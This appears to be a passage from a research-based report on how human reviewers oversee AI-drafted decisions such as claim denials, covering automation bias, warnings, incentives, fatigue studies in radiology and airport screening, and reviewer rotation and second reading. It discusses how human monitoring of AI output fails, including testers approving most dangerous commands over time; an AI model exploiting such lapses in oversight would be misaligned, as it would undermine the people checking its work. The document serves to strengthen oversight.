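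Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the share of AI errors that physicians caught. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of its errors, while those who decided first caught 52%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

The physicians who decided first must have given up correct answers after the AI disagreed, because their accuracy before seeing its advice did not decline significantly over the four blocks. That also makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. Anchoring on the first answer they saw cannot explain the result, because they already had an answer of their own. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians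 to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

Few of them noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Their average trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

The experiment is small and somewhat artificial. The physicians had no patient to examine and rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. An AI that fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases would be unusual in practice.

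Part of the conflict with the 2021 study comes from what each team compared. *To Trust or to Think* compared forcing with explanations, which can increase over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues compared deciding first with seeing the AI's answer first, a baseline that is probably harder to improve on. People also need enough confidence in their own answer to defend it. A doctor unsure about a faint murmur may be less confident than a claims reviewer who has just read two different addresses.

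Other studies suggest that forcing is unreliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In one of the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed its advice less often than when the verdict appeared beside the faces, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

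Deciding first also takes a lot of time, because a reviewer who works out each claim before opening the draft does the work that the AI was supposed to save. An organisation might accept this for account bans or large claims, but probably not for every small refund.

### Explanations and warnings

An AI can include an explanation with every draft, but explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that merely having an explanation may make people trust a language model more. Dovetail describes a study in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic tool and asked hundreds of clinicians to use it. The clinicians' accuracy dropped by 11 percentage points even when the tool provided explanations.

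Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford argue convincingly that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit (Stanford HAI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, 2023). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog*.

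In Laura's case, showing the district and date of the weather search beside her address would meet that condition. A longer account of the weather agent's reasoning would take more time to read and might only make the denial look better supported.

Warnings take even less effort. In the tissue experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. The group that read "20% wrong" copied fewer errors than the uninformed students in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The two informed groups did not differ significantly in that half, although Vicente and Matute stress the benefit of talking about errors instead of accuracy. In a later experiment, participants who got a general warning along with the AI's help still made more mistakes than those who worked without the AI.

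Clinicians also seem to defer to AI sometimes despite being warned about it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether such measures also make people rely less on good advice. They gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in photographs of glass jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and others got guidance without a direct answer. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people relied on the model less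 overall, including when it was right. The disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between their own answer and the model's, but only on the logic questions.

### Training, accountability and pay

Training might do more than a warning if it taught reviewers where the AI tends to fail. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their judgment is likely to go wrong. The team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea but has not yet reported results. In the emissions experiment, workers missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the subject's rules. This suggests that training in those rules could also help, though the experiment did not test it.

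Accountability is also more often recommended than tested. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument that clinicians can protect patients from a faulty AI only if they know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. The same conditions make sense for claims staff. A manager who holds reviewers responsible for every wrong denial but allows them 30 seconds per file has created Elish's crumple zone.

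Paying people for good work has produced mixed results. Beck and colleagues paid workers £1.95 and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a better bonus might work. *Framing an AI with Values* cites Vasconcelos's research as evidence that external rewards can motivate people to engage with explanations.

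A bonus for accuracy is different from a bonus for catches, which could easily backfire. Suppose a reviewer earns *b* for each wrong draft she rejects and loses *c* for each correct one. If she thinks a draft has probability *p* of being wrong, she expects to gain by rejecting it when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

With no penalty for false alarms, *c* is zero and the reviewer gains by rejecting any draft that could be wrong. If the reward is nine times the penalty, she should reject a draft once she thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An employer can therefore set the two amounts to match how suspicious it wants its reviewers to be. But it can pay them only for errors that somebody later confirms, which in ordinary work are a small and unrepresentative share of all errors.

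### When reviewers trust the AI too little

Reviewers can also wrongly reject the AI's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their first impressions. Critics of human review conclude that adding a person makes the results worse where the AI is consistently better than people.

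The heart-sound experiment partly supports them. In the first block, the AI was right about nine of the ten recordings, so a physician who always agreed with it would have scored 90%, but the physicians averaged 81%. They must have overruled about 10% to 20% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one error. The same physicians deferred too little when the AI was good and too much when it was bad, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

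This complicates the case for sceptical reviewers. Some of the emissions workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and their attitudes predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the Greek teachers rated the AI poorly and deferred to it anyway. However, a group can be sceptical on average and still defer, while its more sceptical members defer less. Teachers who felt confident with technology let harsh AI scores stand more than harsh human ones, while the researchers found no clear difference among less confident teachers, so the two experiments may agree more than they first appear to.

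The sceptics also benefited from the mix of cases, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suppose greater distrust raises a reviewer's catch rate from 30% to 50% and her false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%. In 700 cases with the experiment's mix, she catches 80 more errors and raises 12 more false alarms. But in 10,000 drafts of which 1% are wrong, she catches 20 more errors and raises 396 more false alarms.

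Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected draft. If the reviewer replaces it with her own decision, many of the 396 customers could get a wrong answer instead of a correct one. If a colleague rechecks the file and usually restores the correct draft, the main drawbacks are delay and extra staff time, which may be acceptable for stopping 20 wrongful account bans but probably not for stopping 20 small refund errors.

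## Does a rested reviewer catch more errors than a tired one?

The simplest argument for rotating reviewers is that attention fades. If reviewers miss wrong drafts because they have been reading for too long, an employer needs shorter stints more than sceptical reviewers or better explanations. Psychologists have many times produced this fall in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement, in the laboratory. But in the largest studies of people doing their real jobs, it is small or absent over the first hour or two. There is stronger evidence that detection falls in the last hours of a very long shift.

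### From radar screens to break rules

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had airmen watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually, according to a book from the National Academies Press. Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time.

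Similar limits now apply in other jobs. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes, then take at least 10 minutes away from them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites British guidance that gives people who check cervical samples a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

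Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) describe the limit on how long baggage screeners work without a break as a precaution without clear empirical support. In their study, professional screeners did an hour of simulated baggage screening. Performance did not fall with or without breaks, but those who worked straight through reported more distress.

Mackworth's task also gave airmen less time to notice a signal than reviewers have to notice an error. An airman whose mind wandered when the clock hand jumped had no second chance to see that jump, while a wrong claim denial stays on the screen until the reviewer decides.

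### Two readers working in opposite orders

Breast screening in England allows a much better test. Two experts, called readers, separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through the images in batches, normally in the same order as each other. If their attention fades, both will be least attentive for the same women, those at the end of the batch.

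Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy for fatigue. Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned each batch to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. With opposite orders, a fresh reader would see the cases her colleague had reached last. If fatigue was causing misses, the two readers should have disagreed more often in this arrangement and together found more cancers.

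Having readers work in opposite orders made little difference to how often they found cancer or disagreed. Among 1,194,147 women, readers found cancer in 0.88% when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. They disagreed about 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so even that modest gain is unlikely.

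At most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't see it. The short batches are a stronger objection. The median batch was 35 women, and 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers may have finished before they tired.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed this objection in a 2024 analysis covering 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. Readers often went straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers used the time stamp on each decision to reconstruct longer sessions, counting 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They also had three years of follow-up, which revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed.

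Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers detected, did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases, more than two hours' work for most of them. The share of women they recalled dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that drop in the recall rate would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled, nearly all of them healthy.

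Nobody assigned readers to long or short sessions, so these patterns could in principle reflect who worked longest or which cases came first. The researchers checked both possibilities and found that recalls declined during sessions of every length, and also when readers took the same batches in reverse order.

"No significant fall" still leaves room for a small one. The researchers estimated that each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to

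0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

or a drop of about 8% in the cancer detection rate. The interval stretches from a drop of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. The data therefore rule out a collapse in detection of the kind seen among Anthropic's software testers, who caught 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later, but not a gradual decline.

### Seeing less or objecting less

A reviewer can miss more errors over time for two reasons. She may become less able to tell wrong drafts from correct ones, or she may see the same warning signs but need more of them before she objects. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates the two.

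Suppose each draft gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. For correct drafts the levels follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for wrong drafts one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres, called *d′* ("d-prime"), measures her ability, and researchers can calculate it from her results:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

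where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The table compares three illustrative reviewers.

| Reviewer | Ability (*d′*) | Threshold | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the day | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, if only her threshold rises | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, if only her ability falls | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

Her catch rate drops by the same amount in both later cases, so an employer can tell only from her false alarms whether she has lost ability or raised her threshold for objecting. This is why *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research that relies on detection alone. The difference matters because rest is the natural remedy for lost ability, while a manager can also lower a reviewer's threshold by changing what she gains or loses by objecting.

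The English results look more like a change of threshold, because readers recalled fewer women while their *d′* held steady. They missed few additional cancers, probably because their threshold is very low to begin with. They recall about five women for every cancer they find, and many of those women have only minimal signs, so readers can drop the most doubtful recalls without missing many cancers.

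A reviewer who already objects only to glaring errors loses much more by becoming a little more reluctant to object. If the illustrative reviewer raises her threshold from 0 to 0.5, her catch rate falls only from 98% to 93%, while her false alarm rate falls from 50% to 31%. If she raises it from 1.5 to 2, her catch rate falls from 69% to 50%, while her false alarm rate falls only from 7% to 2%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that readers become quicker to stop searching. This may do less harm with a mammogram than with a claim. An experienced reader can sense within a fraction of a second whether an image is abnormal, and that first impression guides the rest of the search. A claims reviewer can't tell at a glance that the district in a weather report doesn't match the customer's address, and will miss the mismatch if they stop reading too early.

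### The Norwegian results

Results from Norway's screening programme are less reassuring. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists to estimate how performance changed with a case's position in the batch.

| Position in batch | Sensitivity | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.4% |
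| 150th | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.3% |

The two countries' results are closer than they first appear. Between the 10th and 200th cases, the Norwegian radiologists' correct positive readings fell by a tenth, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000. That drop is close to the best estimate for England. Their false positives fell by more than a quarter, while English recalls fell by about 30% over a similar stretch. In both countries, readers raised far fewer false alarms as a session went on and may have missed slightly more cancers. The Norwegian researchers could detect the small loss because they had nearly three million readings.

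But their measure of sensitivity is weaker. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it, so cancers that both overlooked weren't counted. Colleagues also seem to have passed some suspicious cases to the next reader for prompt attention, which put more cancers at the start of batches. The researchers left out the first three positions for this reason, but that may not have removed the problem entirely.

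Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 cases. That range is a judgment about how to trade missed cancers against false alarms, since the figures change gradually, with no sudden drop at the 70th case. The right batch size probably also depends on how much there is to read in each case. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers went beyond 50 scans in a batch, perhaps because each scan contains more images than a mammogram. Claims that each include a policy, an invoice and six photographs may tire a reviewer sooner than one-line refund requests.

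### An hour at the baggage scanner

Airport screening comes closer to routine office review, because screeners decide quickly while a queue waits. Airports can also measure catches well, because their software inserts images of weapons and other threats into real X-rays, so the airport knows how many of these planted threats each screener finds.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study that used this system at an international airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners either to keep their usual sessions of about 20 minutes or to work for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they felt tired. The longer sessions averaged 35 minutes. The 22 screeners with longer sessions caught 85.5% of the planted threats, and the 19 with the usual sessions caught 85.7%.

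During the longer sessions, detection stayed stable at low and average workloads but declined when screeners handled many images per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, found the same pattern. When screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower speeds it did not decline.

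This suggests that how fast screeners work matters more than how long they work, although cause and effect could partly run the other way. Buser and colleagues measured workload by the number of images a screener processed, and a screener who becomes careless processes more. A trial that assigned speeds at random would settle the question.

The study was small and took place in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Unlike most approvers of AI drafts, its screeners could stop when they felt tired, and they learned immediately whether they had caught a planted threat. Differences between individual screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time, workload, time of day and the date combined. Choosing and training reviewers may therefore matter more than timing their breaks.

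### The end of a long shift

We can infer little about the tenth hour of work from a two-hour session. In *Fatigue in radiology*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) treat fatigue during a short session and fatigue late in a long shift as separate problems, and consider the second a more promising target for reducing errors.

The largest study of long shifts is *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018). It covers 2.9 million scans read by radiologists at a remote-reading company. Of these, 4,294 had a major discrepancy, meaning a serious difference between the first reading and a later check. These errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major discrepancy also averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. That comparison is weak evidence of fatigue, because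 a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake.

In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), 32 radiologists in advanced training made clinically important errors on 2.5% of scans in the first half of a night assignment and 3.7% in the second half. The second half is also later at night, so the increase could come from the hours already worked, from being awake when people normally sleep, or from both.

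Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011), in *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, report that trainee radiologists in one hospital department had a major discrepancy rate of 1.0% on 12-hour night shifts, rising to 1.8% in the last two hours. After the department cut the shifts to ten hours, the overall rate fell to 0.5% and the late peak disappeared.

The missing hours alone don't seem to explain the whole improvement. If trainees read scans at a steady pace, the last two hours held a sixth of the work, and the rate for the first ten hours must have been about 0.8%. Removing the last two hours should have lowered the average to that level, but it fell to 0.5%. Shorter nights may have left trainees fresher throughout the week, or something else may have changed, since this was a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised trial.

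*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where supervisors corrected night reports no more often than day reports. The radiologists there wrote fewer reports per hour at night, never worked more than 12 hours in a row, and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 after it. This fits the idea that workload and recovery affect error rates, though it doesn't show which of them kept errors down.

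### Which of these jobs is most like approving AI drafts?

Breast screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women in the English trial, similar to the 1% of drafts that are wrong at the illustrative firm. Rare errors therefore don't guarantee that a reviewer's performance will drop sharply within an hour.

The readers' working conditions are much better, however. They form their own view of each image, without an AI draft that proposes an answer. They can spend as long as they need on a difficult case and choose when to rest. They know that cancers will turn up and that a woman could die if they miss one. They read at least 5,000 cases a year to keep their accreditation, and they regularly learn about cancers that screening missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply outside this kind of self-paced medical work.

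An approver of refund drafts may have none of these advantages. If software feeds her the next case and her manager counts cases per hour, her job is more like baggage screening at a busy time, where detection did decline. She may also start with a high threshold for objecting, because rejecting a draft takes more effort than approving it. As she becomes more reluctant to object, the number of errors she catches could then fall by much more than a mammogram reader's does. A specialist who decides 20 large insurance claims a day from the full file is closer to the mammogram reader, and has less need for relief every half-hour.

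The airport figures can't be applied directly to claims review. A fast pace at one airport may be ordinary at another. Meuter and Lacherez counted anything above 5.4 images a minute as fast, but screeners in the longer sessions that Buser and colleagues studied averaged about seven. A claims reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each draft handles only two a minute, but two claims can contain far more to check than seven suitcases.

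### Shifts, breaks and handovers

The evidence for limiting very long shifts is clearer than the evidence for frequent breaks. Reviewers who work a normal eight-hour day finish before the hours when Hanna and colleagues saw errors peak, so an employer has less to gain from shortening that day than from limiting 12-hour nights or overtime after a full day. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest scheduling safety-critical tasks early in a shift. In a claims department, reviewers could decide account bans and large denials in the morning and leave small refunds until later.

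Employers could sensibly start by letting reviewers take breaks when they need them and limiting how many drafts they must clear in an hour. Most of the airport screeners who answered a survey found it hard to continue after about 30 to 40 minutes, and on average they considered about 32 minutes ideal. A fixed 20-minute limit would interrupt many people who could have carried on. But letting reviewers stop helps little if taking breaks puts them behind target, so employers have to set targets that allow for breaks.

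Reviewers can also take a break from reviewing by switching to other work. Airport screeners often move to another position at the checkpoint when their session ends. A reviewer could similarly answer customers' letters for half an hour, although the EDPS advises against mixing oversight with other tasks.

Rotating reviewers too often could slow their work and produce more false alarms. English readers were slowest and recalled the most women at the start of a session, even after a break of only about 20 minutes, and the extra recalls brought no measurable gain in cancers found. A department that swaps reviewers every 20 minutes would keep all of them in this opening phase. This might be worthwhile for approvers who object too rarely, because a lower threshold for objecting could catch more errors. Otherwise it makes sense to hand over at the end of a batch, after the outgoing reviewer has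 decided every file she has opened, so that her replacement doesn't have to restart a half-read claim or trust that someone has already checked it.

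## Does changing the reviewer, or adding a second one, catch more errors?

A reviewer who has approved many similar drafts may stop questioning them, and rest doesn't fix that. The best evidence on whether a new reviewer would do better comes from factory inspectors and company auditors. The inspectors' records support rotation, but an experiment on auditing suggests that it can backfire.

### Inspectors who return to the same plant

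Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants with the plants' later product recalls. Their data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the paper's publisher.

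An investigator can end an inspection by calling for official action, voluntary action or no action. In the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, plants with a "no action" verdict had a recall risk about a third lower than plants where the investigator called for official action. But the verdicts did not reliably predict recalls when the same investigator had inspected the plant before. Whatever the verdict, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third than after the first, though there were only 171 third visits.

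The added risk came from the 1,147 of 1,570 repeat visits that were back to back, with nobody else inspecting the plant in between. When an investigator returned after a colleague's visit, the risk was about 40% lower. That estimate is based on 423 visits, but it suggests that knowing a plant is useful as long as someone else inspects it occasionally. A claims department could copy this by having two reviewers alternate on food-spoilage claims instead of permanently reassigning one of them.

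The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so it may have sent the same people back to plants that were already in trouble. Ball and colleagues controlled for each plant's recent recalls and number of products, and found the same pattern in both routine inspections and those that followed up compliance problems. The outcome of a plant's previous inspection also didn't predict whether its next investigator would be someone who had inspected it before. These checks make it less likely that the way investigators were assigned explains the pattern, but only random assignment could rule that out.

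It is also unclear how familiarity would cause recalls. Investigators called for official action about as often at plants they knew as at new ones, so they did not simply become lenient. Siemsen suggests in the press release that a plant may relax its standards when its managers know the investigator well. Familiarity with a reviewer doesn't make an AI system careless, so that part of the effect would not carry over to claims review. If familiarity instead makes investigators worse at telling good plants from bad ones, reviewers of AI drafts could have the same problem.

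According to INFORMS, rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be cheap at $8,000 per recall, but it is a projection from past records, and the FDA had not tried the new schedule. The figure also depends heavily on which plants get repeat visits. About a third of the inspections were repeats, so if every plant had the same underlying risk, removing the 21% and 57% increases would prevent only about 8% of recalls. A 20% cut is possible if the revisited plants also produce a large share of the recalls.

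### When rotation makes auditors less sceptical

A similar worry applies to company auditors, because one who has worked with the same managers for years may believe them too easily. In 2002, the US Congress required the partner leading a public company's audit to step down from that role after five years. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, reviews the research on how long partners should stay and finds it mixed. Two studies found that audits got worse when partners stayed for a long time, and two found that audits got better. The one published study that directly tested compulsory partner rotation, which was done in Taiwan, found no significant effect on the quality of companies' accounts.

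It is hard to tell from company records whether changing auditors catches more errors. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that auditors tend to drop their most aggressive clients, and that aggressive companies tend to change auditors. Companies that keep the same auditor for years would therefore tend to have cleaner accounts even if the auditor learned nothing in that time.

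To avoid this problem, Bowlin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment, published in 2015. Participants played in anonymous pairs over a computer network, one as the auditor and one as the manager. The manager chose between conservative and aggressive reporting and could make true or false claims to the auditor. The auditor then chose a cheap or an expensive audit. The cheap audit was the better choice for the auditor if the manager had reported conservatively and the worse choice otherwise. The manager gained from aggressive reporting only if the auditor chose the cheap audit. The researchers described all this in neutral terms so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose.

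Some auditors kept the same manager and others rotated. The researchers asked some auditors to assess how likely it was that the manager's claim was true, and others how likely it was that the claim was false. When auditors judged whether claims were true, those who stayed with one manager became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they judged whether claims were false, those who rotated were too trusting. According to the paper, as quoted in the University of Illinois' *Study* (2015), the benefit of a sceptical mindset "disappears and even reverses when auditors rotate".

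Bowlin and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Someone who knows the other party can easily think of reasons to believe a claim when she asks whether it is true, and reasons to doubt it when she asks whether it is false. A newcomer has less to draw on in both cases.

Leigh Coney advises banks to name a weekly "AI skeptic". If the experiment's findings carry over, the role suits someone who knows the cases well, and changing the skeptic every week would waste it. The wording on the review screen could also matter. Asking "Is this denial correct?" directs the reviewer to reasons for approving the denial, while asking "What would make this denial wrong?" directs her to errors, provided she knows enough to think of any.

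The researchers still advise newly rotated auditors to focus on "falsifying (rather than verifying)" what managers tell them, according to the Isenberg School of Management. This advice seems to conflict with their own result, unless extra effort makes up for a newcomer's lack of confidence, which the experiment did not test.

A game like this applies only partly to AI drafts, because the auditors faced a person who could profit by deceiving them, while an AI that searches the wrong district is not trying to deceive anyone. Bowlin and colleagues also published a one-page correction to the paper in 2024. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt that a new reviewer is automatically more sceptical.

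### What a handover costs

A department that rotates its reviewers also loses some of what they know. In testimony that Winn quotes, Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said of an auditor's first two years with a client, "I am not smart enough to know where all the problems are". A reviewer who has spent months on food-spoilage claims may have learned that the weather agent confuses two districts with similar names. Unless someone has written this down, her replacement will approve drafts with that error until she learns about it too.

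Pitt also thought auditors would stop caring in their last year or two because they knew they were losing the client. Supporters of rotation expect the opposite, since an outgoing auditor knows her successor will read her files. Winn tested the two predictions with 98 professional auditors, most of them partners or managers, and analysed the answers of 85. Each planned the coming year's work for three imaginary clients. The largest had taken 1,440 hours the year before. Winn told some auditors that this would be their last year with that client, and varied how likely it was that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, would inspect the work.

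Auditors who were about to leave a client, and who thought an inspection unlikely, planned 62 fewer hours than the year before, a cut of about 4%. They moved time to their next client. Auditors in their last year with a client also planned to spend a larger share of their time on documentation and a smaller share on reviewing the financial statements. When an inspection was likely, outgoing auditors planned only seven fewer hours, which was not a statistically significant change. When asked directly, participants said outgoing partners would work slightly harder than usual, so asking is not a reliable way for a manager to find out whether effort falls before a handover.

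The cut was small, and the auditors were planning imaginary work. The effect probably matters little for refunds, because a reviewer decides each one within minutes and leaves nothing for her successor. The risk is greater for slow cases, such as a disputed account ban, which she can leave open until she moves on. A manager could act as the inspector by rechecking a random sample of decisions from each reviewer's final week and telling reviewers about the check in advance.

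### Errors that keep coming back

Rotation can help even if newcomers are no more alert than the people they replace, because reviewers notice different things. To use illustrative figures, suppose the weather agent confuses two districts and wrongly denies ten claims in a month. Half the reviewers in a large department know the area and each catch this error 40% of the time, while the other half never catch it.

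Rotating reviewers doesn't change the chance of catching an error in a single claim. A randomly chosen reviewer has a 50% chance of knowing the area, and one who does has a 40% chance of catching the error, so the catch rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

With ten claims, the two arrangements differ. If one randomly chosen reviewer handles them all, the probability that she catches the error at least once is

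½ × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.50

because half the time the department has picked someone who can't see it. If a randomly chosen reviewer handles each claim, every claim has a 20% chance of a catch, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

| Ten claims with the same error | One fixed reviewer | A random reviewer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one catch | 50% | 89% |
| Average number of wrong denials approved, if nobody acts on a catch | 8 | 8 |
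| Average number approved, if the first catch leads to a repair | 5.7 | 3.6 |

On average, rotation catches no more of the ten errors, but it spreads the catches out, which makes it much more likely that someone in the department comes across the fault. If that reviewer corrects the district without reporting the fault, only that one customer benefits. The other customers benefit only if the reviewer reports it and someone repairs the weather agent.

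Reporting may not be enough either. If nobody acts when a reviewer first catches the error, the department will on average approve eight of the ten drafts and reject two. A manager who sees that most reviewers accept such drafts could conclude that the two who rejected them were wrong. Someone has to check the disputed files against the evidence instead of counting approvals. Similarly, customer flags can reveal a shared cause only if someone compares them.

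The gain from rotation also depends on how much reviewers differ. If each caught this error 20% of the time, a single fixed reviewer would have the same 89% chance as a rotation of catching it at least once. If none of them could see it, rotation wouldn't help. Michigan's unemployment agency was close to the second case when it averaged claimants' wages, because a replacement investigator would have followed the same practice.

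Many departments already get this benefit without formal rotation. If software sends each new draft to whoever is free, a recurring error soon reaches many reviewers. Rotation helps where one specialist handles every claim of a certain type, though the department may not need to involve everyone. In the example, having two randomly chosen reviewers take turns raises the chance of catching the error at least once from 50% to 71%, about half of the improvement to 89%. This arrangement also loses less expertise than constant rotation and resembles the alternating visits that were associated with fewer recalls at the device plants.

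### A second reader

An organisation can have a second person read the same draft instead of replacing the first reviewer. Breast screening in England shows how much a second reading can add. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from the trial that compared pairs of readers working in the same order with pairs working in opposite orders. When the two readers disagreed about a woman, a third reader or a group made the decision (arbitration).

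The first readers alone would have recalled 58,863 women for further tests and found 8,783 cancers. After a second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women and found 9,656 cancers, which is 10% more cancers with 22% fewer recalls. A more suspicious reader could have found more cancers only by raising more false alarms. Arbitration made it possible to find more cancers with fewer recalls because someone re-examined the disputed cases instead of automatically accepting either reader's verdict.

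Finding those extra cancers took more than a million additional readings, or about 1,280 per cancer. An earlier analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite found that the cancers only the second reader spotted were smaller and lower-grade, and some may never have harmed the patient. A second reviewer of AI drafts might likewise catch mostly subtle or minor errors that the first one missed. That could still be worthwhile for account bans and large claims, where a single error can do serious harm, but hardly for small refunds.

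Second readers were also more likely to agree with the first reader when they could see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues estimated how often second readers agreed with a decision to recall a woman attending her first screening. They agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see the decision and 69.8% when the software hid it, as it did at some centres. Radiologists use the term "alliterative error" for one reader repeating another's mistake. It matters because a needless recall bypasses arbitration when both readers agree on it.

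When the first reader had not recalled a woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first verdict. This is mildly reassuring for a department where one person approves a draft and another confirms it, since the first approval may not make the second person less likely to object. But about 95% of first verdicts in screening were "no recall", so the second reader learned little from seeing one. An approval from a respected senior colleague on a difficult claim could influence the second person more.

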